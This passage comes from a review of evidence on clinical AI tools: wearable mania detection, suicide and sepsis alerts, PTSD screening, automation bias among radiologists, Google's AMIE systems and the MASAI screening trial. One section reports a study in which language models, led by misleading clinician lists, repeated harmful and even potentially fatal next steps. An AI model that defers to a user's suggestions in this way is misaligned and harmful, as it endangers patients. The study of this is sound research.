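| XGBoost, watch data only | 83% | 0.84 | 67% | 11% | 0.19 |
| XGBoost with personal deviations added | 91% | 0.88 | 50% | 17% | 0.25 |

The best model for detecting manic days missed half of them, and about five in six of its flags were false. The model for depressive symptoms, which had 338 depressive days to learn from, did much better, with a sensitivity of 78%, a positive predictive value of 56% and an F1 score of 0.65.

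The figures for mania also come from very few days. Every sensitivity that Wu and colleagues report for mania is a multiple of one-twelfth, which suggests that the test data held 12 manic days and that the best model detected six of them. Since one questionnaire could label seven days, all 59 manic days could have come from as few as nine questionnaires. The researchers do not say whether they kept each patient's days together when they split the data. If they did not, the model may have been trained on Monday to Thursday of a manic week and tested on the Friday, which is much easier than recognising mania in a patient it had not seen before.

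Wu and colleagues compare their 92% sensitivity for mania with the 31% of an earlier study. But the 92% came from a different algorithm, logistic regression, and only 9% of its flags were correct.

### Comparing people with themselves

The last two rows of the table show the effect of adding a personal baseline. For each day, Wu and colleagues gave the model seven more numbers, such as how far the patient's sleep and resting heart rate were from her own average.

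The share of ordinary days wrongly flagged fell from 16% to 8%, but sensitivity also fell, from 67% to 50%. Across all the days in the study, those rates would give about 157 fewer false alarms and 10 more missed manic days. That is an improvement unless missing a manic day is more than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. The ranking did improve, so a lower cutoff might recover some of the missed days.

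A working service could not copy the method exactly, because Wu and colleagues calculated each patient's average over the whole study, including days when the patient was ill and later months, for which a service would not yet have data.

### Warning before an episode

A baseline built on average sleep can miss a change in how regular sleep is. A woman who usually averages 7.5 hours a night still averages 7.5 if she sleeps 5, 10, 6 and 9 hours on four nights. The Mental Elf's *Can sleep and activity changes really predict mania in bipolar disorder?* describes a 2025 study of such irregularity by Ortiz and colleagues. For a year, 164 people with bipolar disorder wore an Oura ring, which records sleep and activity, and rated their mood every week. Fifty had an episode of hypomania. The strongest indicator of hypomania was a change in how much sleep varied over 12 hours, and changes in night-to-night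 variability could appear up to three days before an episode.

Three days is enough time for a phone call and perhaps a change of medication, but hardly enough for a routine appointment. A clinic would also need to know how often sleep becomes just as erratic when no episode follows. Most participants were working or studying. According to The Mental Elf, the sample may be missing more socially excluded patients.

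Other groups report much higher scores than the Taiwanese one. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*, a review by Kutcher, Chakraborty and colleagues of 57 studies published up to February 2026, describes a series from South Korea. One model used sleep data from 111 patients to predict the next day's state, with an AUROC of 0.80 for depression, 0.98 for mania and 0.95 for hypomania. Another model, which used data from 135 patients, predicted three days ahead with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98. In the United States, a nine-month study of 54 people wearing Fitbits reported 0.86 for depression and 0.85 for hypomania.

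When the Korean group tried to predict depression a week ahead, the AUROC dropped to between 0.565 and 0.581, barely better than chance. The model still found about three-quarters of the depressive episodes, but only by raising many false alarms. This study mixed patients with bipolar disorder and patients with major depression, so its results aren't directly comparable with the others. Still, such a drop would not be surprising, because a person who will be manic tomorrow is usually manic today. Much next-day prediction may therefore amount to detecting an episode that has already begun, which can be useful but is not early warning. Only nine of the 57 studies looked for changes before an episode.

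None of the prediction models in the review had undergone external validation, a test on data from outside the study that produced the model, so Kutcher and colleagues consider all of them preliminary. Most of the 57 studies enrolled 50 people or fewer, and a complicated model trained on so few people can learn their habits instead of the signs of an illness.

### When the watch is not charged

Wu and colleagues left missing values out of their analysis, and few studies in the review used a more elaborate method. But missing data can be informative. A watch may be uncharged because its owner forgot the charger on a trip, or because she is too depressed to charge it. Kutcher and colleagues suggest that erratic use might point to mania. In their own work, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder were more likely to recharge their devices and answer questionnaires when their symptoms were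 mild.

If the same holds in bipolar disorder, discarding days without data removes the worst days more often than the good ones, and the reported accuracy then applies mainly to people well enough to wear the watch. Developers could instead give the model the number of hours without data as an input, or have the software send a separate flag such as "No readings for three days". An advisor can easily check that message and ring to ask why.

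The drawback is that the system treats taking the watch off as a possible symptom. A woman who removes it for privacy over a weekend may get a call from her clinic on Monday. Kutcher and colleagues warn that continuous monitoring could become coercive in psychiatry, where some patients are treated against their will. A system that treats missing data as a warning sign would increase that risk.

### Counting the alerts before they arrive

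Hospital records allow much larger tests than watches do. The Mental Health Research Network, a group of US health systems, built a model that estimates the risk of a suicide attempt from diagnoses, medication, earlier attempts and answers to a depression questionnaire. Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues (2020), in *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts*, ran it on a year of records from Kaiser Permanente Northern California, covering 1.4 million mental health visits by about 255,000 patients. Of these patients, 9,054 attempted suicide within 90 days of a visit. The model's AUC on these new patients was 0.82, close to the 0.85 in the original sample.

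The researchers then counted the alerts clinicians would receive at different thresholds. Across the region, the median was 162 alerts per weekday at the 95th percentile of risk, 14 at the 99th and 4 at the 99.5th. The numbers fall faster than the percentiles would suggest (the top 1% of visits should give about a fifth as many alerts as the top 5%), and the paper doesn't explain why. A clinic planning its staffing would do better to count alerts in its own records.

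At the 95th percentile, the sensitivity was 41.3% and the positive predictive value was 6.4%, so about 10 of the 162 daily alerts would concern a patient who went on to attempt suicide within 90 days. If each alert took a clinician half an hour, the 162 alerts would take 81 hours a day, the work of ten people. The 14 daily alerts at the stricter threshold would take seven hours, which one clinician could handle. But the stricter threshold must miss at least as many cases as the looser one, which missed 59%. Kline-Simon and colleagues do not report the stricter threshold's sensitivity, so a manager cannot tell from their figures how many more cases it would miss.

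Many of the alerts would also be repeats. The median patient had 11 visits in the year, and only two alerts a day fell on a patient's first visit. For many of the other alerts, clinicians may already have been worried about the patient. Even a correct alert adds little then, and the study could not measure how often that happened.

### PREVIA and the missing false alarms

In November 2026, researchers at NYU Langone Health published a test of PREVIA, a set of language models that looks for signs of future post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in an injured patient's account of what happened. According to HealthDay (2026), patients had up to three minutes to describe on video the event that brought them to the emergency department. PREVIA looked for signs such as memory gaps or a sense of lost control, weighed them with other risk factors, and wrote a summary for a doctor. A month later, clinicians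 assessed the patients with a standard PTSD interview.

Psychiatric News' *Predicting PTSD in the ED Using Patient Narratives* (2026) reports on a study of 145 patients from two New York trauma centres, 43 of whom developed PTSD. PREVIA flagged 41 of the 43, with a precision of 50%. It must therefore also have flagged about 41 of the 102 patients who did not develop PTSD, which gives a specificity of roughly 60%. The reported accuracy of 78.5% cannot be the share of patients classified correctly, which is about 70%. It is close to the balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

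The university's announcement was more favorable to PREVIA. It said that the system had flagged all 30 patients who later developed PTSD, compared with 89% for a specialist clinician. EconoTimes' *NYU Says AI Tool Flagged All 30 Later PTSD Cases* (2026) points out that the announcement gave no false-positive rate. HealthDay reported that the system had outperformed the doctor. Psychiatric News, however, describes a comparison on 30 randomly chosen patients in which PREVIA and the clinician had similar accuracy.

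The version in Psychiatric News fits the numbers better. No whole number of people is 89% of 30, but a random 30 of these patients would include about nine with PTSD, and eight of nine is 89%. If so, the clinician missed one patient whom PREVIA caught. A difference of one patient is far too small to rank them, particularly without knowing how many false alarms each raised.

Even so, false alarms on this scale may be acceptable. A PTSD screening questionnaire takes 10 to 15 minutes. A hospital that gave one only to the 82 flagged patients would save 10 to 16 hours by not screening the other 63, but it would miss two cases. Only about 28% of emergency departments screen routinely, however, and in the rest PREVIA would create new follow-up work. The researchers also excluded patients too badly injured to consent, who may have the highest risk.

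### The Epic Sepsis Model

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis model from Epic Systems, an electronic health record software company, on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, 7% of which involved sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals had already adopted the model. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the results. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic's own documents and related studies had put it between 0.76 and 0.83. At a threshold within the range Epic suggested, the sensitivity was 33% and the positive predictive value 12%. At that threshold, the model missed about 1,700 of the 2,552 cases and raised roughly seven false alarms for every correct flag.

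The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. TechTarget reports that a later review by researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, put its average AUROC at 0.65. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, even though these hospitals could especially use the help.

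Those figures describe a model that Epic has since replaced. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the second version, released in November 2022. It learns from each hospital's own patients instead of applying the same fixed formula everywhere, and it predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. That is a large improvement, but the positive predictive value was still low, there were still many alerts, and the results varied considerably between institutions.

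A model with a high AUC can disappoint on the ward partly because it scores each patient repeatedly, while researchers often judge it by each patient's highest score during the stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* compares this method with judging every score separately. The new version of the sepsis model had an AUC of 0.86 per patient but only 0.62 per prediction, and its positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%. The per-prediction figures are more relevant to a nurse who sees an alert, because she has to decide what that one score means.

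### Predicting the wrong thing

A nurse can recognize a false sepsis alert by examining the patient, but an error in the choice of what to predict is much harder to see from the bedside. US health systems selected patients for extra care using an algorithm that predicted each patient's future cost instead of illness, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. An audit compared the algorithm's scores with patients' actual health and found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system had spent less on them. Sánchez lists this kind of mistake, "proxy-label misspecification", among the characteristic errors of algorithms.

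Two hypothetical women have equally severe diabetes and kidney disease. One sees her specialists regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other can't get time off work for appointments, and her care costs $5,000. The algorithm predicts both costs perfectly and flags only the first woman. A doctor reviewing the flag sees that she is seriously ill and needs help, and rightly confirms it. Nobody reviews the second woman's case because the algorithm didn't flag her.

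A score that predicts cost can miss patients who are ill. Finding this problem requires comparing the scores of many patients, flagged and unflagged, with a separate measure of how ill they are. An accuracy study that checked the predictions against cost would not reveal it, and better doctors would not solve it, because every flag they see looks reasonable.

The Taiwanese mania model may have a milder version of the same problem. Its target was patients' own answers on a scale designed for trained interviewers. Wu and colleagues cite a review that found such self-ratings valid on phone apps, but acknowledge that patients and clinicians can disagree about how severe depression is. Mania can make patients poor judges of their own state. If a manic patient feels wonderful and reports nothing wrong, the researchers label her week "not manic", and a correct flag for it counts as a false alarm.

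## Experiments with clinicians on simulated cases

To study what clinicians do when an AI system is wrong, researchers give them cases with known answers and make some of the system's output wrong on purpose. An accuracy study can't show this, because it only measures how often the system is wrong.

### When the suggestion is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists took to be a new AI product. No such product existed, and the researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Categories 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is a grey zone, and 4 and 5 point towards cancer. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the readers would come to trust the system. Of the next 40,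 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results:

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. Experience helped only when the suggestion was wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of those mammograms right.

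Every reading came with a suggestion, so the table compares good advice with bad advice but neither with reading unaided. Some of the 60-point gap for inexperienced readers may come from correct suggestions helping them. A reader who copied the system in all of the last 40 cases would have got 28 right, or 70%. Based on the table, the inexperienced readers got about 62% of those cases right and the very experienced about 71%, so the inexperienced readers would have done better by copying. They rejected a fifth of the good suggestions and accepted most of the bad ones, which is the mixture of neglect and bias that Rajpurkar and Topol want to avoid by separating the roles.

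Sánchez points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of any system in clinical use. Also, no patient depended on the answers. If a system misread 2% of mammograms and inexperienced readers followed it just as readily, its errors would lower their accuracy by about one percentage point instead of 18. But they might follow it more readily, since users have little reason to check a system that is nearly always right.

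RSNA (2023), whose journal published the experiment, announced that wrong advice could seriously impair radiologists at every level of expertise. A smaller experiment suggests that this depends on the task. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers searched 20 scans of brain arteries for aneurysms, which are bulges in the artery wall. They read each scan once with the AI's marks and once without. Some marks were false, pointing for example to a harmless widening where a small artery branches off. Inexperienced readers called the scans with false marks unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times.

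This experiment did include unaided readings, so the false marks are the likely cause of the drop. But the 30 readings per group probably came from three people reading ten scans each, and three experts are too few to represent a profession. The kind of output may also matter. A mark on an artery shows the reader exactly where to look, so an expert can see that the widening there is harmless, whereas a category for a whole mammogram doesn't identify a specific area to check.

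### When the system misses something

A system that only places marks can still mislead people by leaving one out. Sánchez describes a 2026 experiment in which ten readers from the breast-screening service of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers fixed their eyes on these cases less often and for less time. They seem to have treated a missing prompt as a sign that the image was clear.

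This is a problem for anyone who hopes to prevent automation bias by limiting software to flags. It also affects the earlier argument for having a doctor look at everyone. Suppose software flags 8 of 10 cancers, and a radiologist confirms all 8 and then looks for the other two. If she finds 71% of what the software misses, together they find about 9.4 cancers. If the absence of a flag lowers that to 39%, they find about 8.8. Her second look still helps, but it finds only a little over half as many of the missed cancers as it would if the software had not influenced her.

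The researchers included far more AI errors than a clinic would see, as Dratsch and colleagues did in their experiment. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only ten readers, and Sánchez treats the result as an early signal. Having many prompts also slowed readers down. AuntMinnie reports that cases with four or more took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none.

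### Changing a rating and changing one's confidence

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty), counts a case of automation bias whenever a resident's answer matches the AI's wrong one. This count may be too high, because the resident might have made the same mistake without the AI. Researchers can address this by asking for an answer both before and after showing the AI's output.

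*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports on residents who reassessed mammograms in this way. When they changed the category, it was sometimes because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI. A resident who feels surer because the software agrees may not have looked at the image again, unlike one who looks again and finds a missed lump.

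A test of a more elaborate system showed the same pattern. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) had 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians work through cases with and without software that charts a patient's risk over time, lists the factors behind it and gives a diagnostic recommendation written by a language model. With the software, the clinicians found the work less taxing and felt more confident, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest gain or loss in accuracy, but if accuracy did not change, the added confidence is useful only to clinicians who were not confident enough before.

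Senior clinicians checked the software's reasoning against the underlying data and took slightly longer over their cases. Junior clinicians explored the data less and used the software more to organise their own analysis. If that difference holds elsewhere, the clinicians least able to recognise a wrong recommendation are also the least likely to investigate it.

### Conclusions in place of flags

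A radiologist can check a mark by looking at one part of an image. A diagnosis drawn from a patient's whole history is harder to check, because checking it takes much the same reasoning as making it. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI helps more with detection than with diagnosis, but stresses that nobody has tested the idea.

The best-known evidence on diagnosis is now mostly of historical interest. In 2024, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through six complex written cases with either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. Blinded experts scored their reasoning. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the results don't rule out a modest benefit. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

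Goh and colleagues proposed, but did not test, several explanations for why the physicians gained so little from a program that outperformed them. The physicians may have asked it poor questions, stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted that idea. Newer models are much stronger but would not necessarily have changed the result, since the physicians gained little from GPT-4 even though it was already well ahead of them. Sánchez, whose search ran to August 2026, found no other randomised trial that compared physicians' open-ended diagnostic reasoning with and without AI. He chose the studies alone and accepted only peer-reviewed publications as primary evidence, so he may have missed some. Most of the newer work described below instead measures how models perform against clinicians or respond to them.

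Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested how physicians respond to a language model's mistakes. They recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Some could consult the model's unmodified suggestions, while the others could consult suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors for three of the six cases. According to Sánchez, the physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately, even though they were free to ignore the model. Langlotz proposed training as a remedy for poor teamwork between doctors and AI, but 20 hours of it did not fully protect these physicians from the planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the errors' effect.

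Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, but some believed it came from an AI system and others believed it came from a human expert. Accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both groups, so the problem may not be specific to AI. "Probable early mania" might mislead the psychiatrist of the woman with the sleep sensor just as much if a colleague had written it. Hospitals that worry about AI suggestions have the same reason to worry about diagnoses in referral letters.

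### How a doctor's opinion steers the software

Clinicians also influence AI systems. A doctor who consults a chatbot often starts by telling it what she thinks. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the answer, using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They gave each case to eight language models in 21 configurations. Each model received the case alone first, then with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

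When given an expert's list of diagnoses, the models reused much of it. The share of their answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with the list rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. The list also raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis, by 20.4 percentage points on average. But the correct diagnosis was on the list, so a model could improve just by copying the list.

Lopez and colleagues also wrote misleading lists that omitted the correct diagnosis, like those an inexperienced clinician might produce. These lowered the share of answers containing the correct diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o, an older model from OpenAI, lost 29.8 points, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points when it answered without a reasoning stage and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at its higher reasoning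 settings. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning made no consistent difference.

The misleading lists also recommended harmful next steps, which independent clinicians had graded by severity. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps in the worst grade, those that could lead to a patient's death. Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 11.1%. Lopez and colleagues found two partial remedies. Running each case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average rate for potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. Telling three newer models that the clinician was unsure recovered much of their lost accuracy.

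If a doctor tells an AI system that she suspects mania and it writes a fluent paragraph concluding that mania is likely, she may mistake her own idea, repeated back to her, for a second opinion. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, an independent doctor's confirmation multiplied the odds of illness by 9. Repeating the first doctor's idea should not change the odds, however persuasive the paragraph is.

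### Who should read first

These experiments suggest that the doctor and the software should each reach a conclusion before seeing the other's. The software can store its result until the doctor has written down her own. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* that radiologists in a large Swedish screening trial read each mammogram first without the AI's marks and then with them. Radiologists who work in this order search the whole image before they learn whether the AI found anything, so a negative result cannot make them stop early.

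The case for this order is still an inference, because neither Dratsch and colleagues nor the eye-tracking researchers assigned radiologists to different orders and compared the results. The residents who reassessed their mammograms had read them first, and some still deferred to the AI afterwards. Reading twice also takes time.

Software sometimes has to flag a reading first, because a psychiatrist cannot look through every patient's sleep record each morning. But the software's interpretation can come later. The psychiatrist could see "3 hours below average", talk to the patient, and write down her own explanation before the screen shows "probable early mania". If the two explanations disagree, she has a reason to ask more questions, and the record shows what she thought before the software could influence her.

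### How Google's system takes a history

The Google system introduced earlier, which drafts a diagnosis for a doctor and withholds it from the patient, uses a different order. The system, g-AMIE, is a guardrailed version of the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, which Google built to hold diagnostic conversations. Vedadi and colleagues divide its work among several AI agents, which are programs with their own instructions.

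The first agent talks to the patient by text, in three phases. In the first, it asks about the main complaint, other symptoms, past illnesses and relevant personal history, and updates a summary before each reply. The second phase starts when the agent has enough information to draw up a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that might explain the symptoms) or reaches a limit on the number of turns. It then asks questions to tell those conditions apart, revising the list as it goes. In the third phase, it presents its summary to the patient, invites corrections and questions, and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

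A second agent checks every reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains individual medical advice, the agent rewrites it, with up to three attempts. Vedadi and colleagues added this check because worried patients press for answers, and a model trained to be helpful may give one. When an actor asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, the system acknowledged the worry but said it could not discuss specific possibilities.

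A third agent turns the conversation into a SOAP note. It writes the Subjective and Objective parts first, then the Assessment and Plan, and finally a message to the patient. The overseeing physician sees the transcript, the note and the message side by side as she edits the drafts and decides whether to approve them.

The system begins interpreting the case long before it writes the Assessment. From the second phase on, its tentative diagnoses determine which questions it asks the patient. If one of them is a heart problem, it will ask more about chest pain than about sleep. A physician who saw only the transcript would not be influenced by the drafted diagnosis, but the history she read would still be shaped by the system's tentative ones.

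### The 60-scenario simulation

To test the arrangement, Vedadi and colleagues had actors play patients in 60 scenarios. Half involved conditions that British guidance expects a physician assistant to handle, and half did not. Each actor played the same scenario with g-AMIE, with one of 20 early-career physicians, and with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians all worked by text, had the same instruction not to give individual advice, and wrote their own notes and draft messages. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and another 19 physicians judged the results.

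| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Consultations that definitely contained it | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overseer accepted the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Overseer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20% |

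By the first measure, g-AMIE gave some advice in 6 of the 60 consultations, though none of these was a clear violation. In one borderline case, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. In another, a nurse practitioner explained a patient's pathology report to her and mentioned a link with cancer. An early-career physician clearly broke the rule in a consultation about epilepsy medication during pregnancy, by telling the patient to have blood tests before the overseer had approved that plan. A single evaluator judged each consultation, and such judgements are difficult. When three people labelled 1,309 turns from earlier conversations, they agreed on 80%. The difference of one consultation between g-AMIE and the nurse practitioners and physician assistants is therefore not meaningful, although the early-career physicians clearly found it harder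 to withhold advice.

g-AMIE's lead in diagnosis is large, though a separate AI program did the scoring. It also covered 64.2% of the warning signs that the scenario writers thought worth asking about, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians. It made things up or misremembered about as often as they did. In one case it overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so judged gallbladder inflammation less likely than it should have.

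Overseeing took the physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation. The consultation times come from an earlier study by the same research programme, because no group in this experiment carried out full consultations. Reviewing g-AMIE's long notes took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' notes, and the overseers described the work as demanding.

The bottom row of the table best shows what a human reader adds. The overseers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. For the early-career physicians, the edits improved the diagnosis in 12 of 60. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that part of this could be regression to the mean, because a very good draft has more room to get worse than to get better. Evaluators and overseers may also have wanted different things from a note. The overseers reliably corrected invented details, but in 26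 of g-AMIE's 60 cases, the evaluators thought that the overseer had not edited the patient's message appropriately. In this test, the review kept a physician responsible for the decision but did not reliably improve the diagnosis.

The guardrail kept g-AMIE's interpretation from patients, but overseers saw it and started from a finished diagnosis. If that diagnosis was wrong, they were in much the same position as the physicians whom Qazi and colleagues deliberately gave errors. Nobody knows how much g-AMIE's drafts influenced the overseers, because no overseer worked from the transcript alone. A future experiment could hide g-AMIE's Assessment and Plan from some overseers until they had written their own.

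Vedadi and colleagues, all employees of Google's parent company Alphabet, warn against treating the result as a contest between AI and clinicians. They designed the workflow around the AI. The clinicians had no training in consulting by text or in withholding their opinions, and many physicians learn to form a diagnosis while taking a history. The overseers had no special training either, and some wanted to contact the patient directly, which the interface did not allow.

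### From actors to patients

A later version of the underlying system has talked to real patients, but without the guardrail. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults with urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history and then told them which diagnoses they might want to discuss with their doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary that included the list of diagnoses, so both patient and doctor saw the AI's interpretation before the visit.

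A supervising physician watched each conversation live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress. None of the supervisors stopped a conversation, but they stepped in to speak to the patient three times: once to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. After each chat, the supervisor went over it with the patient and corrected any errors. The patients rated AMIE highly, but they filled in the questionnaire after this review, so their ratings may partly reflect the physician's help.

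Eight weeks later, reviewers looked up each patient's final diagnosis. For the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 88 cases and ranked it first in 55. Blinded evaluators rated AMIE's diagnoses and the doctors' about equally good, but found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective.

These comparisons are not fully independent, because AMIE may have influenced some of the diagnoses it was scored against. For 52 of the 98 patients, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test, and that clinician may have read AMIE's list first. If the clinician adopted a wrong suggestion from AMIE, AMIE would still be scored as correct. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in this group than among patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, though this may be because self-limiting illnesses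 are easier to recognise. In the surveys from doctors who had read the material, 57% said that it had definitely or probably changed what they did. The supervisors warned about this kind of anchoring in their interviews.

Doctors returned surveys for 60 visits, and in 16 of these they said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary from AMIE. Staff had to email the documents because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records, so better software might help. In the g-AMIE simulation, by contrast, reading the note was the overseer's whole task.

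The Boston study had no comparison group, and it excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health complaints. Patients also needed a computer and had to have English as their main language. Two patients whose records gave another reason for the visit still turned out during the chat to want help with an excluded problem, one with a pregnancy and one with a mental health problem. A service that relies on the booked reason to keep psychiatric patients away from an untested chatbot will therefore miss some of them.

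Google has also moved AMIE from text to video. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), AMIE matched or outperformed primary care physicians on core clinical skills across 100 scenarios with actors. The physicians were better at building rapport, and AMIE had trouble with fine anatomical detail, rapid movement and subtle emotion. Recognizing subtle emotion would matter a great deal in a consultation about possible mania, where the psychiatrist has to judge whether the woman is happy about her new baby or unusually elated.

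### What a simulation can settle

Some of these experiments had to be simulated because it would be unethical to give a radiologist false advice about a woman waiting to hear whether she has breast cancer. With actors or old mammograms, researchers can introduce errors deliberately. Because they know the right answer and control when the software is wrong, they can trace a drop in accuracy to the bad advice. They can also give several groups the same case, which a hospital can't do with a living patient.

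Simulations cannot show how often such errors will harm a hospital's patients. In practice, clinicians work with a system for months and learn where it fails, or stop paying attention to it. They are tired and interrupted, but they know that a mistake could kill someone. Some of these conditions make errors more likely and others make them less likely, so a figure such as the fall from 71% to 39% could overstate or understate what happens in a clinic.

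A written case also removes much of what a person can contribute. The physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues had the same text as GPT-4 and could not call anyone. The psychiatrist in the sleep example can ask about the baby, the night shifts and the new pills, and can hear how fast the woman is talking. Giving the doctor and the software identical information allows a fair comparison of their reasoning, but it doesn't test the doctor's ability to gather more information, which is one of the main reasons for having a person interpret the flag.

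## Randomised trials in screening and acute medicine

A randomised trial assigns patients at random to receive the AI-assisted service or not, so a difference in results larger than chance would produce comes from the service. The patients are real, and the software's errors occur at their usual rate rather than being planted by experimenters. Such trials exist for breast screening, colonoscopy and stroke.

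### How the MASAI trial divides the work

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram every 18 months to two years, and two radiologists normally read each one. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) compared this double reading with using an AI risk score to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*).

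The software scores each examination from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist reads examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software marks suspicious areas on the image. The radiologist reads the mammogram without the marks, then switches them on and looks again. The radiologist, not the software, decides whether to clear the woman, recall her for more tests, or refer the case to a meeting where two radiologists decide together.

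Radiologists see the score but not the marks during the first reading, so that reading is not independent of the software. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms at low scores, knowing that cancer is rare there, and to miss fewer cancers at a score of 10, knowing that it is common there. The plan was risky because readers in the eye-tracking experiment overlooked more cancers when the AI had not marked them.

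### More cancers from fewer readings

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to one arrangement or the other, and 172 declined to take part. The detection results come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last three rows of the table come from the two-year follow-up, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

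| Result | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screening rounds | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
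| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, the radiologists found 76 more cancers, raised seven more false alarms and did 44% fewer readings. Nobody measured how much time this saved. Lång and colleagues assume a speed of 50 examinations an hour, which would put the saving at about 970 hours, or less if checking the AI's marks slowed the radiologists down.

The radiologists rejected many of the software's most urgent flags. The 1% of examinations with the highest risk carried a special label, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They recalled only 38.9% of them. In an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women in the trial, half of whom had AI-supported screening, radiologists recalled 189 of the 490 women with the label, and 136 of the 189 had cancer. Recalling the other 301 would have increased total recalls in the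 AI-supported group by about a third.

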